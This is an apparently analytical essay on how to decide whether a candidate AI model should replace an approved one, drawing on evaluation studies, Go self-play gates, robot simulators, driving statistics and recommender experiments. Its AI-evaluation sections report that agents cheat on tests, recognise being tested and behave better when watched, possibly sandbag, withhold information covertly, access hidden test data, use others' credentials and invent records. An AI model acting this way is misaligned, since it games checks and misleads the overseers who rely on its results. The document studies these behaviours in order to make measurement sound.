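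*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The repeats show how consistently an agent behaves in one scenario, but they add no new ones. The difference between 4 and 60 percent is far too large to come from the choice of scenarios, but a difference between 1 and 4 percent might disappear with another 25.

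### Three readings of one model

A company that detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated (METR, 2026).

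In the coding-agent comparison, the same choice can decide whether the candidate is promoted. The candidate alone succeeded on 115 bug reports and the incumbent alone on 85. Suppose the candidate cheated on 60 reports, 40 that the incumbent had failed and 20 that the incumbent had solved.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) | Coding-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 75 wins, 105 losses |
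| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 75 wins, 85 losses |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | 115 wins, 85 losses |

Under the last rule the candidate passes the sign test. Under the first it is significantly worse than the incumbent.

How cheating is scored also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks against other models. When cheating counts as failure, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, so the other two ways of scoring would put GPT-5.6 Sol above that minimum.

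METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

For a promotion gate, cheating should count as failure, because the customer doesn't get a working repair. Someone assessing how dangerous a model could be has more reason to look at the highest figure as well. Either way, the company has to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

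### How researchers measure recognition of a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that reasoning about tests makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret.

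Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested also rose from near zero to almost the level of US models within a few months.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. Yet it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. A company that counted only these mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

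OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, including when it didn't say so. He suspects that the newer model realised it was being tested on biology and did worse as a result. He calls this effectively *sandbagging*, or holding back in a test, whether or not the model chose to do it. One outside evaluator found large improvements where OpenAI's own tests found little, which fits his suspicion, but differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

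### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the comparison only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with Apollo Research, reports that special training reduced o3's rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI warned that some of this reduction might be due to growing awareness of tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers showed that recognising a test lowered the rate of covert actions.

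A later OpenAI study found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that success was 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test than in real use, and that the models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

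The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 percent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

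The test cases roughly matched real ones, and there were only six models. But the intervention is good evidence that the purpose a model assumes can change its behaviour, so a company can't correct for test awareness by always assuming that the model will behave worse in real use.

### Why the comparison with the incumbent is biased

If both models reacted to tests in the same way and equally often, the scores would be wrong but the comparison could still be fair. The bias arises when the candidate recognises more tests. Let u be an agent's rate of misconduct in real use, r its rate in tests it recognises, and a the share of tests it recognises. If it behaves as usual in the other tests, then:

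measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × r

Suppose two coding agents both skip a required security check in 10 percent of real jobs and unrecognised tests, but in only 1 percent of tests they recognise. If the incumbent recognises 20 percent of the tests and the candidate 80 percent, their measured failure rates are 8.2 percent and 2.8 percent. On 2,000 tasks, that is 164 failures against 56, which strongly favours the candidate even though it is no safer in real jobs. If the agents failed more often in tests they recognised, as in the test of respecting warnings, the same difference in recognition would make the candidate look worse than it is.

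peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, provides a small real example. The test was a *honeypot*, an environment that deliberately offers a chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34 percent. When peralice added one line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, the rates fell to 53 and 7 percent. The newer model's lead doubled, from 23 to 46 points, although nothing about either model had changed.

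The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on peralice's wider benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although the two models scored the same on Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, so its low cheating rate in honeypots may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

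*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* makes a similar objection to OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the earlier Sol. The evidence was a higher test score, but Astra was highly aware of tests.

Some evidence suggests that comparisons remain useful. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. However, the gap between test and real use varied by 27 points among the six models, so a small lead on the test could easily reverse in real use.

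### Hidden and fixed evaluators

Like the Infinity Machine, Gray Swan hides its test items, but it does so to keep them out of training data. The items also have to stay hidden during the test, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about tests that were supposed to be hidden.

Protecting a scorer from tampering doesn't correct its errors, as the Infinity Machine's backwards scoring range showed. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward fell even though the reward models never changed during optimisation and the language model had no way to edit them.

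Asking the same scorer several times doesn't necessarily help. Lu proves that a majority vote of N independent checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), provided each check is correct at least two-thirds of the time. With 101 checks, that probability is below 0.4 percent. But if a bad patch fools the scorer two-thirds of the time, a vote over that many checks will almost certainly accept it. Repeated calls to one model may also share mistakes, in which case they aren't independent.

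A second scorer that isn't used to generate or choose candidates offers better protection, because the search can't exploit its particular faults. For the coding agents, engineers could read the 115 patches that gave the candidate its wins. They would also need to check a sample of the tied tasks, since the candidate may have cheated on reports that the incumbent solved honestly.

### Tasks taken from real use

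A test built from real work gives the candidate fewer signs that it is artificial. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's version, in which the candidate continues recent conversations stripped of identifying details. For coding agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. The candidate can take a different route from the original agent without touching a live system. Anthropic also builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts.

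Outsiders rarely have such records, so OpenAI examined public conversations as a substitute. It had five models write new replies to about 100,000 of them and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with its estimates for real use. Older public conversations may miss current failures because people now use AI differently.

OpenAI says that inconsistent tool responses can reveal an artificial environment even when the task is real, and that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This is a particular problem for a promotion gate, because the candidate usually belongs to the newer generation. A company that improves its tests should therefore rerun the incumbent on the new ones instead of reusing its old scores.

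Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, argues that a model can always suspect it is being tested without spoiling the results, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. He claims to have made tests that models can't distinguish from real data. By his standard, a company should measure how often each model suspects it is being tested, both in the evaluation and in real work.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which search for misconduct by changing the tasks and watching how the model responds. Among other failures, they found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for comparing models. If the auditors searched only the candidate, these tests would favour the incumbent, so auditors should search both models.

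### Checks of internal activity

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers with access to its internal activity can check for this by identifying patterns associated with, for example, fake or suspicious content, then suppressing those patterns and running the test again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When some of the patterns were suppressed, the model mentioned tests less and showed more misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the ordinary test made it look better behaved than it was.

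Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested might also damage its general reasoning, which could itself cause bad behaviour. Commenters in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* discuss a control Anthropic has used, in which researchers disturb the model's activity in random directions. They expect later controls to match the loss of performance from suppression as well. One commenter notes that Anthropic didn't repeat all its alignment tests with awareness suppressed.

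A promotion gate would need to run this check on both models. If suppressing awareness shrinks the candidate's lead more than the matched control does, the lead probably depended on recognising the test. A company that only rents its models can't run this check, but it can repeat peralice's simpler experiment by telling both models that they are in a test and seeing whether the difference between them changes.

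Training a model not to mention tests would make the problem worse. Hobbhahn warns that attempts to reduce a model's awareness of being tested may only make that awareness less visible, and METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning.

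## Games and simulators as test settings

Games are about the easiest setting for a promotion gate. A test game of Go is a real game, so the developer doesn't have to ask whether the test resembles the task. Generating new games takes only computing time, so the developer never has to reuse an evaluation set. Developers of Go and chess programs have tried strict gates, loose gates and no gate.

### AlphaGo Zero's 400-game gate

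AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes three processes that run at the same time. The currently approved network, the incumbent, plays 25,000 games against itself in each round. A training program adjusts a second neural network to predict the moves and winners in the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, an evaluator plays a copy of that second network against the incumbent in 400 games. If the copy wins more than 55 percent of them, it becomes the incumbent and generates the next games, and later copies are tested against it.

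The threshold is above 50 percent "to avoid selecting on noise alone". When two equally strong players play 400 games, the number of wins has a standard deviation of 10. A candidate needs more than 220 wins, which is just over two standard deviations above the expected 200, so one that is equally strong passes about 2 percent of the time. A candidate with a true win rate of 52 percent passes about 10 percent of the time, and one with a true win rate of 55 percent passes about half the time.

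The gate mostly delays small improvements, because training continues from the latest weights whether or not the last copy passed. A network that improves slightly every 1,000 steps therefore builds its lead over the same incumbent until it wins. In the forest experiment, by contrast, small gains that the even-split gate rejected were lost.

AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run had 700,000 steps and produced a candidate every 1,000 steps, or about 700 in all. If every candidate had been only as strong as the incumbent, about 14 would still have passed by chance. Such false passes would hardly have mattered here, because the program went from random play to winning 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Testing 700 candidates at 400 games each takes 280,000 games, about 6 percent of the 4.9 million the run generated for training.

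These error rates assume that the 400 games are independent. In test games, AlphaGo Zero always plays the move it has searched most, without the randomness of its training games, so two networks could play similar games many times. The search adds some variety by rotating or reflecting positions at random before evaluating them.

### Loosening the gate or removing it

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, did not test each new network against the current one before adopting it. The training program continually updated a single network and always used the latest version to generate self-play games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). After training, AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

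The match is good evidence that a program can become extremely strong without a gate. It doesn't show that removing the gate helped, because AlphaZero also trained on twice as many positions per step, estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, and no longer used rotated and reflected boards. An equally strong program would win at least 60 games out of 100 about 3 percent of the time, so AlphaZero's true advantage may be small.

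In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained small networks from scratch for 12 hours, with and without an evaluation step. The network trained without one, as in AlphaZero, won all 100 games. They had expected this because, on equivalent hardware, training without the step gets through more work in the same time. But 12 hours is early in training, when most new versions are probably better than the last and waiting for evaluations slows progress the most. To find out whether selection itself does any harm, they would have needed to compare the methods after equal amounts of training instead of equal time.

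The strength of Tian and colleagues' program varied a lot from one version to the next, even late in training. They therefore compared versions in pairs to choose one for release, rather than as a gate during training, and released the version from step 1.29 million of a 1.5-million-step run.

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaZero's chess program, loosened its test for adopting new networks in March 2018. Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, announced that a new network could replace the old one even if it lost the match by up to 50 points on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 43 percent of games. He called this basically "always-promote", with a safeguard against large regressions.

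The discussion that followed covers most of the arguments for and against a loose gate. One participant, jkiliani, argued that a network learns faster if it soon plays the moves it has just trained on, and that a network with a serious bug would still fail the gate. Michel Van den Bergh added that a setback might become an improvement after more training. But a user called GK noted that three of the last four networks had passed with losses of 46, 28 and 18 points. Together they had lost more than a network that the gate rejected for losing 56, which shows how losses can accumulate under a non-inferiority gate.

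Lyudmil Antonov thought the new rule had slowed progress. He counted about 30 networks that had only kept the program at the same strength, though he admitted that the slowdown began before the change. Van den Bergh replied that the project's progress graph couldn't settle the question, because it used the same matches to select networks and to measure their improvement. If every network were equally strong and the gate accepted any that won a 400-game match, this bias would make each winner appear to gain about 14 Elo points. After ten promotions, the graph would show a gain of about 140 points with no real improvement.

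Other projects compromised. SAI, another Go project, found that training without a gate was robust on small boards, but strength went up and down. It now trains a few networks in each generation and promotes the one that does best against the previous generation's network, even if it wins fewer than half its games. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, required a new network to win only 100 of 200 games, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

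| Candidate's true win rate | AlphaGo Zero: over 220 wins in 400 | KataGo: at least 100 wins in 200 | Leela Chess Zero: no worse than −50 Elo in about 600 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | practically never passes | under 1% | 7% |
| 45% | practically never passes | 9% | 85% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% | over 99% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% | over 99% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% | over 99% |

The percentages are calculated by treating the games as independent and ignoring draws. KataGo's gate is lenient enough to pass most small improvements, so it provides no real protection against candidates that are only as strong as the approved network, but it still stops clearly weaker ones. The loose Leela rule stops only severe failures.

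These choices make sense for self-play, where a false promotion makes the training data slightly worse and the next version can recover. They are weak evidence about how strict a gate should be when a promoted model goes straight to customers. Even the KataGo project is more careful about which network it recommends. According to *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, the "strongest confidently-rated" network is the one with the highest rating after subtracting two standard deviations. A network rated 13,250 with a standard deviation of 40 would therefore rank below one rated 13,230 with a standard deviation of 10. A user still noticed the chosen network's rating falling as more results came in, as tends to happen when something is selected for a high score.

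A gate can also use a different measure from the one used in training. The Go program in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) trained to win by as many points as possible, but a candidate had to win at least 55 percent of 400 games to replace the incumbent. A network that won by large margins but lost too many games would have failed.

### When strength is not a single scale

Comparing each candidate with the latest incumbent works best if the winner of a match is always the stronger player overall, which games don't guarantee. Suppose that, as in rock, paper, scissors, network B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each in 60 percent of games. AlphaGo Zero's gate would pass each of these winners about 98 percent of the time. After three promotions the system would be back at A, but a rating that adds up the gains from each match would have risen by about 210 Elo points.

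Tian and colleagues found a milder case in their own training run. The rating they got by comparing consecutive versions rose fairly steadily, but it rose more when they compared versions at shorter intervals, and a reliable measure of strength shouldn't depend on the interval. They also played a tournament among all the versions and used *Nash averaging*, which rates each version against a mixture of opponents chosen, using game theory, to be the hardest to exploit. This second rating showed that the program had got worse between training steps 300,000 and 400,000, a decline that didn't appear at all in the first rating.

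In the Leela Chess Zero project, network 92 was rated 130 points below network 83 but apparently finished about 20 points ahead when the two played each other. Van den Bergh suggested that the networks played only a few openings, which changed over time. If so, each match measured strength in different openings, and there was no reason to expect the results to be additive.

Attacks on KataGo provide the most serious evidence that a program can beat strong opponents and still lose to weak ones. KataGo had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had itself won all 20 of its games against top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports programs that won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo without being good at Go. KataGo remained vulnerable after it had trained to defend against such attacks.

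A gate that only plays the candidate against the incumbent would be very unlikely to reveal the weakness the attacker exploits, since neither plays like the attacker. A strong new network can also have other weaknesses. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a very small network from 2025 that may match or beat many older, larger ones in normal games. It may also be unusually weak when very large groups of stones are at stake, because it has too few layers to process information from the whole board.

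A better test would pit each candidate against a wider set of opponents, including old versions and programs built to exploit weaknesses. An attacker trained only against the approved model would make the candidate look safer than it is, so a fair test would require training a new attacker against each model. This would take far more computation than playing 400 games. The same reasoning applies outside games. A coding agent that repairs more ordinary bugs than the old one may be easier to trick with a malicious bug report.

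### Two ways to check a robot simulator

In robotics, the test may differ from the real task. A *policy* is the program that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Testing one on a real arm is slow, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and the arm occasionally has to be replaced. A simulator is much faster, but its images look slightly different from real ones, and its objects slide, tip and stick differently. Before using a simulator to decide whether a new policy can replace the approved one, the developer has to run some policies in both settings and check whether the results agree.

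The usual first check is the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 if the simulated scores rise in a straight line with the real ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A simulator can do well on this check without predicting the actual success rate. If every policy scores exactly 20 points lower in simulation, the correlation is still 1, and a gate would still choose the right policy.

SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot test scenes, introduced a second measure. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) argues that a straight line isn't necessary either, as long as better policies get higher scores. It also argues that some ranking mistakes matter more than others. Swapping two policies that really succeed 60 and 59 percent of the time does little harm, whereas swapping 60 and 20 is a disaster. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, takes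 this into account:

violation for policies i and j = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = the average, over all policies, of each one's largest violation

Here R is a policy's real success rate. An MMRV of zero means that the simulator ordered every pair correctly. For example, suppose four policies are tried in both settings:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
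|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 5 points |
| C | 55% | 35% | 5 points |
| D | 20% | 5% | 0 |

The simulated rates are 15 to 30 points too low, but the simulator is excellent by both measures, with a correlation of 0.98 and an MMRV of only 2.5 points. If B were the incumbent and C the candidate, though, a gate that relied on this simulator would approve C, the worse policy.

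*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also reports the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings and so would treat the swap of B and C the same as a swap of two policies 40 points apart. The paper adds MMRV for that reason.

### Why a good simulator can still pick the wrong policy

Researchers usually check a simulator on policies of very different quality, because a wide spread makes it easier to see whether simulated and real results agree. A promotion gate usually compares two versions of the same policy that differ by only a few points, so the overall correlation is a poor guide to whether the simulator will rank them correctly.

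Suppose the policies in a validation study have real success rates with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the simulator adds an independent error to each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between simulated and real success rates is about 0.93. But a candidate that is really 5 points worse than the incumbent will score higher in the simulator about 36 percent of the time, because the difference between their simulator errors has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

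Running a million simulated trials would not help, because more trials reduce the random error in each score but leave the simulator's own error unchanged. The calculation assumes that the simulator's errors for the two policies are independent. An unrealistic table surface, for example, may well affect the scores of two versions of one policy in the same way, which would make the comparison more reliable. A developer can only find out whether the errors are shared by validating the simulator on pairs of similar versions.

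A correlation calculated across several tasks can also be high just because some tasks are easier than others, both in the simulator and in the real world. Suppose two methods really succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time on an easy task and 20 and 10 percent on a hard one, while the simulator gives 80 and 90 percent on the easy task and 10 and 20 percent on the hard one. The correlation over the four pairs of a method and a task is 0.96, although the simulator ranks the wrong method first on both tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates its correlations over 16 such pairs and argues that combining tasks gives a more reliable estimate of overall agreement. It also reports MMRV within each task, which would expose this kind of mistake.

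### Reconstructed scenes and learned video

Recent work tries to make simulators easier to build and more accurate. *SimFoundry* (2026) automates the creation of scenes and checks them against real results with the correlation and MMRV. It generates scenes for both training and testing policies, so a company that used it for both would need to keep the two sets separate. Otherwise, the candidate might score higher than the incumbent only because it was trained on the test scenes.

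*MANIGUARD* (2026), which measures safety as well as success, provides the most useful result for a promotion gate. It tested three policies in four matched settings, both in simulation and on a real robot, and calculated the correlation between simulated and real results across the 12 policy-setting pairs.

| Measure | Correlation between simulated and real results |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
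| Success without a safety violation | 0.88 |
| Rate of safety violations | 0.09 |

The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real robot in all four settings. But for the violation rate, it got the order right in only two of the six cases where it showed a clear difference. With only 12 results, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the simulator may be somewhat informative about safety, but the study gives no reason to rely on it for that.

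Each measure in the gate needs its own validation. A company could easily overlook this and use a simulator validated on task success to check a safety limit too. Putting a cup in a drawer may depend mostly on choosing roughly the right movements, but a centimetre's difference or the way the cup tips can determine whether the robot bumps something on the way.

Simulation still revealed a real safety problem in that study. One policy, a version of Nvidia's GR00T, knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real robot. A developer can confirm a failure like this with a few real trials, even when the simulated failure rate is unreliable.

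Another approach replaces the hand-built simulator with a video model. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the images that the cameras would probably show next, and the policy responds to those images. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared such a system with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks, and reports that the system predicted the versions' relative performance. Google DeepMind was testing its own system. A video model has no explicit physics, so it might show a gripper picking up an object that the real gripper would have missed. A candidate could then score well by making movements that only look successful.

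### Blind trials on a real robot

A company can also automate trials on a real robot. *AutoEval* (2025) compared three alternatives to human-run tests, which it treats as the gold standard: its own automated trials on a real arm, the SIMPLER simulator, and a policy's error in predicting recorded movements. The automated trials agreed closely with the human-run ones, with a high correlation and a low mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Automated trials on a real arm avoid errors in simulated physics, but each trial running at the same time needs its own arm.

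In tests run by people, the person who places the objects can make a trial easier without meaning to, and often also decides whether a clumsy attempt counts as a success. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) therefore used blind trials, in which the operator doesn't know which policy is controlling the robot. It also randomised their order so that changes in lighting or gripper wear during the day wouldn't consistently favour one policy.

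Blinding removes bias, but chance can still affect the result. Suppose the candidate succeeds in 35 of 50 real trials and the incumbent in 28 of 50. If the two policies were equally good, the candidate would still lead by at least those 14 points about 9 percent of the time. If the true success rates were 70 and 56 percent, a company would need about 145 trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

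Snyder and colleagues, from Princeton and the Toyota Research Institute, designed a sequential test for this situation in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). The company sets the allowed error and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the two success counts determine whether the test stops with a winner or continues. Because the maximum is fixed, the test can use its whole error allowance by the last trial, which gives it an advantage over a betting test that allows for an unlimited run. Snyder and colleagues report that it needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than other leading sequential methods, which can save days of work on a robot.

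### Where the 275 million miles come from

Real-world trials can't establish how often a driving system kills someone, which is the most important question about it. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the vehicles in such a trial would have to drive, starting from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles.

By the rule of three, n miles without a death give a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n on the system's fatality rate. That limit comes down to the human rate when:

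n ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need twelve and a half years to drive the required 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The developer would also have to keep the software unchanged throughout, because a new version can have new faults and the old version's record may not apply to it.

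Comparing a candidate driving system with the approved one takes even more driving than evaluating one system alone. Suppose the approved system is as safe as the average human driver and the candidate causes 20 percent fewer deaths. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at a 5 percent significance level, each system would have to drive about 25 billion miles.

Developers can get answers sooner by counting minor crashes or hard braking, which are much more common than fatal crashes. These counts help only if they rise and fall with fatal crashes. A more cautious version might brake hard more often but kill fewer people, and an approval test based on hard braking would reject it.

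### Checking a driving simulator against the road

Simulation helps developers compare a new driving model with the approved one, partly because most miles are uneventful. A developer can take the few seconds in which another car pulled out unexpectedly and run both models through them thousands of times, changing the speeds and distances. The simplest method replays the recorded movements of everyone else. But if the new model brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the recorded car behind will drive into it because it can't react. The simulated road users therefore need to respond to the new model, and the developer has to check that they respond like real people.

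*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali and colleagues, 2023), published by the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a way to measure how realistic a traffic simulator is. The simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. The evaluation uses these versions to estimate how probable the real outcome was for each of several features, such as each road user's speed, acceleration, distance from others and distance from the edge of the road. A simulator scores well if the real outcomes were usually probable by this estimate.

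Using many versions is important because there is no single correct continuation. A driver reaching an amber light may stop or go. A simulator that always made the driver stop would do well on recordings where the driver stopped and badly on the others, while one that made the driver stop as often as real drivers do would do better overall.

The challenge deliberately covers only part of the problem. It uses the positions and movements of road users rather than camera images, so it can't show whether a candidate would have noticed a cyclist in the rain. It also simulates only road users who are present in the opening second, which excludes a child who runs out from behind a van three seconds later.

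Road data record only how people reacted to the incumbent and to each other, so they have the same gap as a lender's logs. The simulator is therefore least reliable where the candidate differs most from the incumbent. If the candidate merges more assertively than any car in the recordings, for example, the simulator has to extrapolate how other drivers would respond.

A developer can test some of these guesses by recording the simulator's predictions for the candidate before it goes on the road, then comparing them with the results. If hard braking occurs about once every 1,000 miles, the developer can measure its rate to within about 6 percent over the first million miles, which is enough to reveal a large error in the simulator. At the average US rate, about 0.01 deaths would be expected over the same distance, too few to measure the death rate.

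## Shadow runs and small releases in live systems

Shopping and travel websites can try a new model on millions of customers and choose at random who gets it. They have therefore published some of the best evidence on what happens when a candidate that beat the existing model *offline*, meaning on stored data, goes live.

### Better scores without more bookings

*150 successful machine learning models* (2019) describes the experience of Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez at the travel site Booking.com, which then had about 150 models in use. As Data Science Central's *Surprise* explains, the three compared 23 models with proposed replacements, first offline and then in randomised live experiments. The offline score for a classifier was the probability that it rates a random positive case above a random negative one. A ranker scored higher the closer it put the right answer to the top of its list.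 The live experiments measured business results such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who make a booking.

Most of the replacements scored better offline, but the correlation between the offline gain and the change in conversion rate was −0.1. With 23 pairs, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a weak positive relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Random error in the live results also pulls the correlation towards zero. The study covers only candidates that seemed worth a live trial, so it isn't evidence that a terrible model would have done as well as a good one.

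The Booking.com team offers several explanations, but the correlation alone isn't enough to choose between them. The old model may already have produced nearly all the bookings that a model of its kind could. Customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. The offline score may also reward something that doesn't lead to more bookings. For example, one model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them to compare, faced too many near-identical choices, and booked less.

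Another explanation is that two good models rarely disagree. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) gives the example of a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and a replacement that is right 90 percent of the time. Even if the replacement corrects every old error, the two disagree in only 30 percent of cases. Models that are 98 and 99 percent accurate disagree in at most 3 percent. The replacement can't affect people for whom the models agree, because both treat them the same way.

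Airbnb's *OptiCover* (2026) describes another case of a system built around the wrong target. The system chooses each listing's cover photo by predicting which one visitors will click. In three live tests against the photos hosts had chosen, the team found that more engagement on a page did not necessarily bring more bookings.

### Where offline scores pick the winner

Offline measures predicted live results much better in Amazon's product search. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of rankers by units sold, using *interleaving*, which merges the results of both rankers into one list and shows it to the same customer. The best offline measures picked the ranker that sold more in 94 percent of pairs, and in 97 percent of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference. These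 figures imply that they were right in only nine of the other 13 pairs. When a gate compares two versions of one model, many comparisons will be this close.

Measures that used actual purchases as the label did well, but those that used an estimated probability of purchase, adjusted for a product's position on the page, agreed with sales only 62 to 78 percent of the time. Much of the difference between Amazon's and Booking.com's results may be because Amazon studied one task with an offline target very close to the live one, while Booking.com pooled many different tasks. Amazon measured only whether the offline score picked the right winner, so some of those winners may have gained too little to matter.

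Other evidence on whether offline results predict live ones is just as mixed. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), estimates from logged traffic rose almost linearly with live click rates. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline scores tracked revenue more closely at one stage of an advertising system than at another. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) found that offline metrics do predict live performance, but that each further offline gain brings a smaller live one. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review, found only a few studies in which offline results had predicted live ones, and concluded that each business must check this for itself. A company can do so by keeping the offline and live results of every candidate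 it releases, including the disappointing ones.

### How many changes help

Most ideas that reach a live experiment don't work. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that fewer than a third improve the measure they were designed to improve, and that the share is lower at Bing, its search engine, where years of work have used up the easy gains. Dmitriev (2016), also writing about Microsoft, reports that roughly a third of ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. Kohavi, in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, says about 10 to 20 percent of ideas succeed at Bing.

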